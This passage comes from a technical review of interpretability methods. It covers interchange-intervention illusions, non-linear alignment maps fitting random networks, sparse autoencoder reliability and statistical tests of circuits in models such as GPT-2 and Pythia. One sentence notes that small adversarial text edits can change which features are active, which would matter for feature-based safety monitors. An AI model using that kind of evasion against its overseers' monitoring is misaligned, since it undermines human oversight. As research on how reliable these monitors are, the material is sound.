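These totals exaggerate the disagreement between explanations. Circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately, and so is the same algorithm in two different places. In the network with $A$ and $B$, both places would be correct. A more serious finding is that two different algorithms passed every interchange in the same network, so the tests could not show which one the network used, if either. We don't yet know whether this also happens in large language models, because nobody can search them exhaustively.

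### A patch through an inactive pathway

Many experimenters interchange only part of a layer, often a single direction in its activations. Let $h_b$ be the activations on a base input, $h_s$ those on a source input, and $v$ a vector of length 1. The interchange along $v$ is

$$h_b' = h_b + (v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h_b)\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that intervening on $v$ can change the output as a new value of some factor would, even when the network doesn't store that factor in $v$.

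For example, take a factor that is either +1 or −1 and a layer with two activations. The first, $h_1$, copies the factor, but later layers ignore it. The second, $h_2$, can affect the output but is 0 for every ordinary input. The factor reaches the output by a separate route, $c$, which bypasses this layer. The output is

$$y = c + 2h_2.$$

If the factor is −1 in the base input and +1 in the source input, then $h_b = (-1, 0)$ and $h_s = (1, 0)$, and the outputs are −1 and +1. Now interchange along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$:

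$$h_b' = (-1,0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1).$$

The output becomes $-1 + 2\times 1 = +1$, as if the factor had changed. But the layer normally has no effect on the output. Intervening along the direction $v$ changes the output because $v$ combines an activation that differs between the two inputs with another that can change the output, although neither activation does both.

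Copying the whole layer instead gives $(1, 0)$ and leaves the output at −1. If copying part of a layer changes the output but copying all of it does not, the partial copy may be acting through a pathway that is normally inactive. This comparison isn't conclusive, because later layers could also compensate for the full copy and hide its effect.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a language model that completes sentences like "Anna and Ben went out. Ben gave the keys to". To answer "Anna", the model has to identify the name that appears only once. Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for name position in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output,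 and further experiments on the model's internal computation supported this second result. They argue that interchanges in the residual stream are less likely to create this illusion.

The example has another possible description. Define $p = (h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $q = (h_1-h_2)/\sqrt2$, so that

$$h_2 = \frac{p-q}{\sqrt2}.$$

On ordinary inputs $p$ and $q$ are equal, so each encodes the factor and their effects on the output cancel. On this view, the interchange changed a real variable, $p$, and upset its balance with $q$. Makelov and colleagues accept that a network could contain such a pair, but they find this implausible as a general explanation, because their results suggest that every feed-forward layer between two components that communicate the factor would have to contain one.

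Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed distributed alignment search, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). As Méloux and colleagues summarise one of the reply's arguments, the explanations this method finds are still useful because they let people predict and manipulate the model. This is a good answer for someone who only wants to steer the model, but it is a weaker defence of a claim about the mechanism, because success with one kind of intervention may not extend to others. In the example, someone who believed that the layer carried the factor would expect removing the layer to change the output, but $y$ would still equal $c$.

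### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

An experimenter can test a whole algorithm the same way as a single factor. *Causal abstraction* is the idea that an algorithm describes a network if changing any of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the network's activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this idea as a common language for research on how networks work internally.

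Suppose a network receives four objects and should answer "yes" if the first pair and the last pair both match, or if neither does. One algorithm first computes $v_1$, whether objects 1 and 2 match, and $v_2$, whether objects 3 and 4 match. It then answers "yes" if $v_1 = v_2$. Take a base input where both pairs match and a source input where the first pair doesn't. If we copy $v_1$ from the source to the base, the algorithm's answer changes from "yes" to "no". If the network uses this algorithm, its answer should also change when we copy the part of its activations that supposedly represents $v_1$. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

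The experimenter finds that part with an *alignment map* $\varphi$, an invertible function that separates a layer's activations into a part $u$ for the variable and a remainder $r$. The interchange takes $u$ from the source and $r$ from the base:

$$\varphi(h_s) = (u_s, r_s), \qquad \varphi(h_b) = (u_b, r_b), \qquad h_b' = \varphi^{-1}(u_s, r_b).$$

Distributed alignment search trains the map $\varphi$ to make the network give the algorithm's answer after each interchange. Unlike Brodjian and colleagues' editors, the map is therefore trained on the output that an edit should produce, and a flexible enough map can learn to force that output.

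Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\varphi$ can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that satisfies five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
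4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The result covers only interchanges that use values from actual inputs, which is how experimenters usually apply the method.

Such a map can exist because the network's normal behaviour doesn't restrict what $\varphi^{-1}$ returns for a mixture $(u_s, r_b)$ that no ordinary input produces. Because different inputs have different activations, $u_s$ and $r_b$ can be enough to identify the source and the base. The map can then look up the algorithm's answer for that pair and return activations that make the network output it. The intervention can therefore succeed even if the algorithm is contained in the map and not in the network.

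Training may not find a map even if one exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it would. On the task with four objects, linear maps matched the algorithm well in the early layers of a trained network but much less well in the third. An experimenter using only linear maps might have concluded that the network computes the matches early, but non-linear maps were nearly perfect in all three layers. Non-linear maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. However, for an algorithm that copies the first object before computing the answer, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small, because the activations do seem to identify the first object.

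They also used the sentence-completion task about the two people, with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% on models with random weights. These maps could also match the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. So a good score in practice doesn't depend on the fifth assumption, even though the proof does.

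These maps worked on new examples from the same source, so they had learned more than a list of individual sentences. But their accuracy was low on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. An explanation of how the model handles names in general should also have worked for new names.

A linear $\varphi$ cannot look up a separate answer for each mixture, because where it sends the two parts determines the activations for every combination of them. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy followed the model's own performance fairly closely. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model could do the task.

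This makes the linear result better, though not conclusive, evidence about the model. Sutter and colleagues report that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps too may have learned part of the task. The researchers also say they have no formal justification for preferring linear maps. A linear restriction also can't rule out the inactive pathway described above, since that interchange used a single direction.

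### Incomplete edits and side effects

An edit can mislead even when the network uses the chosen direction, because it may change the intended factor only partly or change other factors too.

Suppose linear readouts for an object's colour and size have weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. To change the colour reading from 1 to −1, an experimenter adds $(-2, 0)$ to the activations. This also lowers the size reading by $0.6\times 2 = 1.2$, so a change in the output could be due to either factor. Adding $(-2, 1.5)$ instead leaves the size reading unchanged, because $0.6\times(-2) + 0.8\times 1.5 = 0$. But the experimenter can make this correction only for factors they have measured.

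Incomplete changes are most likely when a network encodes a factor in many directions, as the video encoders did with a ball's motion. If an experimenter changes only one of these directions and the output stays the same, the network may still be using the others. Removing more directions makes the change more complete but increases the risk of removing something else.

It therefore helps to report, with each edit, how far a readout of the target factor moved towards its new value and how far readouts of other factors moved from their old ones. The target readout should not be the probe that guided the edit, since an edit such as pseudoinverse injection can satisfy that probe by construction. These measurements show whether the experimenter made the intended change, which helps in interpreting the output.

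### What the remedies can rule out

More varied interventions can rule out explanations that fit simpler tests equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that when at least one candidate explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect candidates or leave it the same. In the two-path example, setting $A$ and $B$ separately reduces three candidates to one. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to add, particularly if a backup operates only on some inputs.

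A restricted alignment map can rule out explanations that depend on a lookup table, but it may also miss real ones. In the earlier E6 example, where a disc's owner depends on whether two activations are equal, no linear map could isolate ownership. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends presenting such a restriction as an assumption rather than a finding.

An experimenter can detect overfitting by training the map on some interventions and testing it on others, if the two sets differ enough. In Pythia, new names exposed the flexible maps, but new sentences with familiar names did not. For the task with four objects, an experimenter could train the map on interchanges of $v_1$ and $v_2$ separately and then test it on both together. Such a test would not reveal an inactive pathway like the one in the vector example, because the same direction works there for every pair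 of inputs. Copying the whole layer is a better check for that. Another check is a comparison with random networks or random circuits, which leads to the statistical tests of circuits discussed later.

If several explanations still fit equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. For the two-path network under ordinary ablation, a researcher would report that either pathway is enough to produce the behaviour and that the evidence doesn't show which one the network uses. An engineer who knew only about $A$ might remove it to stop the behaviour, but the behaviour would continue.

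## Finding factors without labels

The tests described so far start with a factor that the researcher already has in mind, such as the colour of a disc or the direction of a ball, so they miss any variable that nobody thought of. Other methods find candidate factors without labels, and a person or a language model names them afterwards.

### Variational autoencoders and disentanglement

The encoder of a variational autoencoder turns an image $x$ into a few numbers $z$, with a bell curve for each instead of an exact value. The decoder has to reconstruct the image from a random draw. Training maximises

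$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder for departing from $p(z)$, in which the numbers are independent standard Gaussians. The ordinary version has $\beta=1$. In 2017, Higgins and colleagues raised $\beta$ to encourage each number to represent a single factor, a property called disentanglement.

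The penalty, averaged over the data, includes the *total correlation*, $\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\prod_j q(z_j))$, which is zero only if the numbers in $z$ are independent. It also includes the information that $z$ carries about the image, so a high $\beta$ makes reconstructions blurry. Later versions penalise the total correlation separately. But the impossibility theorem implies that mixed factors can be independent too.

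To score disentanglement, researchers need data whose true factors $v_1,\dots,v_K$ they know. The *mutual information gap*, from Chen and colleagues (2018), checks whether a single number holds most of the information about each factor:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \frac{I(z_{j_k};v_k) - \max_{j\neq j_k} I(z_j;v_k)}{H(v_k)}.$$

Here $z_{j_k}$ is the number with the most information about $v_k$, and $H(v_k)$ is the factor's entropy. Suppose a disc has four equally likely positions, so $H=2$ bits. If one number carries 1.8 bits about the position and the next best carries 0.2, the gap is $(1.8-0.2)/2=0.8$. If both carry 1 bit, the gap is 0. But a number that encodes both position and brightness can still have a large gap for each.

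The *interventional robustness score*, from Suter and colleagues (2019), detects that fault. It sets one factor $v_i$ to a value $a$, then changes the other factors to values $b$ and measures how far the average of $z_j$ moves:

$$\text{IRS} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_a\big[\max_b \big|\mathbb{E}[z_j\mid do(v_i=a)] - \mathbb{E}[z_j\mid do(v_i=a, v_{-i}=b)]\big|\big]}{\max_{v}\big|\mathbb{E}[z_j] - \mathbb{E}[z_j\mid do(v)]\big|}.$$

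Suppose position and brightness each range evenly from −1 to 1. A number equal to the position scores 1 for position. A number equal to the sum of position and brightness can move up to 1 from its average when only brightness changes and up to 2 when both change, so it scores 0.5 for position.

Locatello and colleagues compared six methods on seven datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the seed, so a run with a poor setting could outscore a run with a good one by chance.

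Disentanglement researchers responded by adding information to the training data, such as pairs of images that differ in only some factors. Researchers who wanted to understand existing networks used a different kind of autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder proposes features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, decomposes the activations $h$ of a network that someone has already trained. It approximates them as a sum of directions $d_j$, each multiplied by a strength $z_j\geq0$:

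$$\hat h = b + \sum_{j=1}^m z_j d_j.$$

A *feature* is one of these directions together with the rule by which the encoder calculates its strength. An SAE usually has many times more features than the network has activations, because many researchers believe that networks store more factors than they have dimensions. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j,$$

so the SAE has to reconstruct the activations with few and weak features. Each direction normally has length 1, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making directions longer and strengths smaller. A popular variant, TopK, has no penalty but keeps only the $k$ largest strengths.

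Sparsity can rule out a rotated solution. Suppose a network represents "cat" as $(1,0)$ and "lorry" as $(0,1)$, and the two concepts never occur together. Features along those directions reconstruct either one with a total strength of 1. Diagonal features such as $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$ can also reconstruct "cat", but with a total strength of about 1.41.

If the two factors always occur together at equal strength, however, the activations are $(1,1)$, and the penalty is 2 with separate features but only 1.41 with a single feature along the diagonal. The penalty is therefore lower for the true factors only if they vary separately in the data.

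Researchers label a feature by collecting texts that activate it strongly and asking a language model to describe what the texts have in common. They score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict the feature's activity. In "detection", the model picks out the texts that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature.

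### Readable features in an untrained network

A high score shows that a label predicts when a feature is active, but not that the network learned the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. As a control, they replaced each word's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so a word had a different embedding each time it appeared.

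With 100 features sampled per SAE, the fuzzing scores for the largest trained model and its random copies overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random copies of the smallest models scored lower than the trained versions. Bricken and colleagues had earlier also found that these scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

Random networks can yield readable features because they preserve patterns in their input. If the input is $x=Dz$, where $z$ contains a few active factors, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, so the same factors appear in new directions. In an untrained Pythia, for example, one feature responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". A language model can easily describe such a feature, and may do so correctly.

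Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct words activate each feature. In trained networks, features became less tied to single words in later layers, and some responded to many words but still had accurate descriptions. Features of the random copies mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. This difference is better evidence of learning than the average score, but a feature can respond to many words without representing something abstract. The control's features, for example, responded to many words because they made no sense.

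### Random directions in a trained network

Randomising the SAE instead of the network tests whether good scores mean that the features are correct. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and activated about 20 of them in each example. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

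A method can reconstruct the data well and still find almost none of the true factors. When all directions were equally common, three of the types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data were sufficient to determine the directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

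The true features in real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues used SAEs with partly random weights as a comparison, training them on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random directions throughout training, and a *frozen encoder* keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate a feature. A *soft-frozen decoder* can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

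The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and their labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. In a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak, they scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

But a soft-frozen direction can still have a large learned component. It can equal $0.8r+0.6u$, where $r$ is a random direction and $u$ is a learned direction orthogonal to $r$. Its cosine similarity with $u$ is then 0.6, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The near tie shows that a large random component hardly changes the scores, not that learning contributed nothing.

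The fully frozen versions did worse, explaining only 58–60% of the variance. Editing scores were 0.57–0.62 with a frozen decoder and about 0.63 with a frozen encoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7. These results weaken the paper's claim that its baselines match trained SAEs on all the standard measures. The frozen versions did nearly as well as ordinary SAEs when evaluators picked the single best feature for predicting a concept. A frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as an ordinary SAE, and a frozen encoder scored 0.65. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

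### Different seeds, different features

If SAEs find a network's true factors, two SAEs trained on that network with different random seeds should find the same ones. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds and reported that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reached a different conclusion with larger SAEs.

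"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compared pairs of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same activations in the same order, with only the random seed changed. Each feature in one SAE was paired with a feature in the other to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, while SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

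SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty agreed more between runs than TopK SAEs, and smaller SAEs agreed more than larger ones. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier reports of stability came from smaller SAEs with the penalty. Some features that appear in only one run are still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865, but its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only about 0.10.

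Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the small language model GPT-2 and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, with a looser matching rule and a smaller SAE than in the previous study. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Descriptions of unstable features also tended to be more superficial, and 38.9% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable features.

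Unstable features also occupied similar regions of the activation space in different runs. Two runs can cover the same plane but divide it along different axes, as in the rotation example, and so share no features. But the region had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so knowing it narrows down the factors only a little.

A feature can be stable across seeds and still be wrong. When two factors always occur together, training may produce the same merged feature from every seed, because the penalty favours it.

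### Features as probes

A feature that represents a real factor should help detect that factor in new data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, it trained a linear probe on up to 128 SAE features, chosen because their activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. It compared these probes with five kinds of ordinary probe trained directly on the activations of the language model, Gemma-2-9B.

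The comparison simulates a practitioner who uses validation data to pick a method, then applies it to new examples. With plenty of data, the practitioner would have picked the SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. The SAE probes did not improve average performance when examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. With mislabelled training data, a plain linear probe did better on average than the SAE probes.

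An earlier result, more favourable to SAE probes, may have come from a weak comparison. SAE probes that could use a whole text beat ordinary probes limited to its last word fragment in 19.6% of comparisons. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the SAE probes won only 8.7%.

When a probe trained on SAE features does worse than a plain probe, that isn't strong evidence that the features are false. The plain probe can use everything in the activations, including what the SAE loses in reconstruction. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true factors might give a probe only a small advantage.

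Tests on changed inputs are more informative about what a feature represents. One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected that phrase in English sentences almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 where guessing gives 0.5. On French translations of the sentences, the score fell to 0.64. The feature did not activate on the French phrase at all, so the label was too broad. Across eight tasks with similarly changed inputs, SAE probes often generalised worse than plain linear probes.

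Much smaller changes can also cause failures. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searched for small edits to a text that would change which features were active. In most of the scenarios it tried, it found edits that did this with little effect on the language model's own activations. Ordinary users would rarely make such edits by accident, but they matter if someone uses features to monitor a model for dangerous behaviour.

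### Assumptions that would determine the factors

Training on data from varied conditions can rule out representations that mix factors. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello and others trained on pairs of images that share at least one factor. If only a disc's position changes between the two images, a representation with separate factors changes in one number, while a rotated representation, which mixes the factors, changes in two. They proved that knowing how many factors changed is enough to separate them, even without knowing which ones changed. Their practical method reliably learned disentangled factors on several standard datasets.

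A researcher who controls the camera can make sure that only a few factors change between two pictures, but one who takes neighbouring frames from a video has to assume it. Methods that use many environments have a similar problem, because a researcher can check that the data differ between environments but not whether the hidden mechanisms changed in the required way.

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, rely instead on *causal minimality*, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. In their model of images, parts combine into wholes, so wheels and handlebars in the right arrangement make a bicycle. They prove that another model of the same data must contain the same concepts, apart from their order and a separate rescaling of each, if it uses no more links per concept and the true process meets several conditions:

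- The image determines the concepts. A wheel hidden behind a wall would violate this.
- The relevant probabilities vary smoothly.
- A whole with $n$ parts takes at least $n+1$ values that affect those parts in sufficiently different ways.
- For every part, there is a set of wholes that have only that part in common.

If cars have wheels and doors, and bicycles have wheels and handlebars, wheels are the only part they share, so the last condition holds for wheels. If handlebars occur only on bicycles and scooters, anything with handlebars also has wheels, so the condition fails for handlebars. Kong and colleagues similarly explain that a model will learn knights and horses as one concept if they always appear together.

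A researcher can test these conditions in a simulation with known parts, but not directly on photographs, because checking which wholes share a part requires knowing the parts already. The theorem limits the links between concepts, whereas in practice Kong and colleagues train SAEs that limit how many features are active. They apply the SAEs at three stages of image generation in Stable Diffusion, then use a causal discovery algorithm to connect the features into a graph.

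Features from the earliest, noisiest stage had the widest effects, as the theory predicts. The strongest feature at that stage covered 53% of the image on average, compared with 27% for the strongest at the latest stage, and switching it off changed the image much more. Diffusion models generally set the overall layout early, though, so any change at that stage might have wide effects. The experiment supports an ordering from coarse to fine but does not show that the individual features are the true concepts.

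### The case for imperfect features

An SAE feature is useful if it lets someone predict or change what a model does, even if another training run would have found a different one. Defenders of SAEs therefore don't have to claim that the features are unique. Paulo and Belrose themselves call them a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations.

Image editing provides some of the best evidence for this view. Kong and colleagues used features to stop Stable Diffusion from producing nudity. On one set of prompts designed to provoke it, the rate of detected nudity fell from 98.7% to 0.66%, and image quality on ordinary prompts hardly changed. Kong and colleagues claim the best results on every benchmark, but rival methods did better on two of them in the paper's results table. On one of these, the features reduced the rate to 2.11%, while a rival method reduced it to 0.70%.

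Kantamneni and colleagues also cite studies in which SAE features helped remove bias from classifiers and stop a model from writing a certain kind of code, though each study examined a single case. In their own work, a feature for ungrammatical text exposed errors in a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. This one feature was much more accurate than a plain probe on sentences that at least two of three language models judged to be mislabelled. But the plain probe could also be used to find that the dataset contained errors.

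Successful edits are weaker evidence that the model itself uses the features. The fact-editing test shares a weakness with distributed alignment search, because researchers train the choice of features to copy on the result the edit should produce. This helps explain how an SAE with entirely random directions could still score 0.57–0.62. An engineer who only wants to remove nudity can measure the output directly and doesn't need the feature to be unique, but still needs to test the feature on prompts unlike those used to choose it.

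## Statistical tests of a proposed circuit, and trials on models with known mechanisms

Most of the tests so far concern one factor at a time, but someone who proposes a circuit for a whole behaviour claims that its components produce the behaviour, that the rest of the network isn't needed, and that no component is superfluous. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned these claims into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from earlier research.

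One of the six is a circuit for comparing years in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", the model should continue with a number above 73. The model's score on this prompt is the probability it gives to numbers above 73 minus the probability it gives to the other numbers.

Shi and colleagues describe the network as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) and feed-forward layers, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. A circuit is a set of edges. To run it alone, the experimenter has to replace the activations on the edges outside it, usually with activations from a corrupted prompt, here one with 1901 in place of 1973. The replacement activations still come from an ordinary sentence, but only the circuit's edges carry information about the 73.

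### Tests of an ideal circuit

Let $s(M)$ be the full model's score on a random prompt, $s(C)$ the circuit's score, and $s(\bar C)$ the score of the network without the circuit.

*Equivalence.* A circuit that does the whole job should beat the full model about as often as it loses to it. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ \left|P\big(s(C) > s(M)\big) - \tfrac12\right| < 0.1.$$

The statistic is the distance between one half and the share of prompts on which the circuit scores higher. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least this large if the true share were 0.6, the edge of the allowed range.

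*Independence.* If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the rest of the network should have a score unrelated to the model's:

$$H_0:\ s(\bar C) \perp s(M).$$

The statistic is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, which detects both linear and non-linear relationships. The tester shuffles the model's scores among the prompts many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that show a stronger relationship than the real pairing.

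*Minimality.* Let $\delta(e)$ be the average change in the score, up or down, when the tester removes edge $e$ from the circuit. To find out how large this change is for an unnecessary edge, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges $r$, and repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times. For each edge of the circuit, they test

$$H_0:\ P\big(\delta(e) > \delta(r)\big) > 0.9.$$

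The statistic is the share of random edges that matter less than $e$, and a binomial test gives the p-value. If the null is rejected, $e$ is judged unnecessary, and a single unnecessary edge makes the circuit fail.

| Circuit | Beats full model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (two circuits) | always tied | pass | pass (p = 1.00) | pass |
| Induction | 3% of prompts | fail | pass (p = 0.67) | pass |
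| Names | 24% | fail | fail (p = 0.01) | fail |
| Comparing years | 7% | fail | fail (p < 0.001) | fail |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail (p = 0.01) | unclear |

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the true circuit in advance. The other circuits come from trained networks. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "ley" after the second "Durs" in a text about the Dursleys. The names circuit completes sentences like the earlier one about Anna and Ben, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passes the test for minimality. The paper's main table lists a pass, but according to its appendix, fewer than half of the circuit's edges stand out from random ones.

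The equivalence test measures how often a circuit outscores the model, but not by how much. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass. A circuit that fails the test may therefore still approximate the model well.

A pass in this table means only that the tester found no significant evidence against the circuit, and passing is easier when there is little data. The dataset for the induction circuit has 40 sequences, so the independence test may have missed a real relationship. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a faulty circuit.

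### Comparison with random circuits

Two more tests start from the opposite assumption, that the circuit falls short. In the *sufficiency* test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has less than a 90% chance of matching the model's scores more closely than a random circuit does. Shi and colleagues draw 100 random circuits and calculate the share that the candidate beats. To reject the null hypothesis at the usual 5% level, the candidate has to beat at least 96 of them, because a candidate with a true rate of 90% would do that only about 2% of the time.

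The difficulty of the test depends on the size of the random circuits. The circuits for names and for comparing years beat random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges, while the docstring and induction circuits beat those containing 30%. These circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, even though most failed the stricter tests. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the circuit for comparing years, and about 20% from the names circuit, with little effect on how well either matched the model.

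The *partial necessity* test compares the damage from removing the candidate with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. The null hypothesis is that removing the candidate does more damage at most 90% of the time, and the test again estimates this share from 100 random circuits. All four circuits from trained networks passed when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the network, but the docstring circuit failed when they were drawn from the whole network.

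For the names and the years, removing the candidate circuit did more damage than removing the entire network when activations from corrupted prompts replaced the missing edges, but not when zeros did. The damage therefore depends partly on what the experimenter puts in place of the missing edges, and Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

### Circuits that change with the data

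These tests take the circuit as given, but researchers find a circuit using a particular set of prompts, and a different set might have led to a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation for a common family of search methods in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*.

For each prompt, these methods score every edge by how much the model's output changes when the edge carries its activation from the corrupted prompt. Computing this exactly for every edge is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates it by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in that activation. Because the gradient can change between the two prompts, EAP-IG averages it over several steps from one to the other. The method then averages each edge's scores over all prompts and uses these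 averages to select edges.

Bootstrapping shows how much the selection of edges depends on the prompts. Suppose there are five prompts, and we keep edges with an average score above 0.5.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Edge B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.52 |

The circuit includes both edges. We then draw five prompts at random from the same five, allowing repeats. If the draw is 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, edge B averages 0.36 and is dropped. If it is 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, edge B averages 0.68 and stays. Edge A stays in every draw.

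Méloux and colleagues drew 100 such datasets for each task and repeated the whole search on each. They compared every pair of resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number of edges in either:

$$J = \frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}.$$

Méloux and colleagues used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks, which involved names, comparing years, and matching a verb to its subject. The average index was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest 0.8, or about 89% shared edges, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

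The average was 0.790 for new datasets of the same general kind and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. This is odd, because new datasets should vary at least as much as equally large resamples of a single dataset. Differences between the experiments, such as the number of prompts, may explain part of the gap. The paraphrasing experiment also left out the verb task.

Some variation comes from the network itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact score of an edge typically varied between prompts by about half of its average, and EAP's approximate scores often varied by more than their average. But if the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean. Edges far above the cutoff should therefore stay in the circuit, while those near it should be included only some of the time. Méloux and colleagues accept that a few borderline edges might explain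 some of the instability.

The choice of search settings can matter more than the choice of prompts. On the year task, the researchers ran seven variants of the search on the instruction-trained version of Llama. One produced a circuit of 28 edges and another a circuit of 10, and the two shared only three edges (an index of 0.086). Yet the first disagreed with the full model on 19% of prompts and the second on 20%, as one would expect if the network has redundant pathways.

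The results on the other two tasks are harder to interpret. On the names task, the lowest index was 0.071, but the two circuits had only six and nine edges, so a single edge makes a large difference. Both circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so neither was a good explanation of it. On the verb task, each variant's circuit had an index of at least 0.53 with the most typical circuit.

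As with the features of sparse autoencoders, a stable circuit can still be wrong.

### Many tests at once

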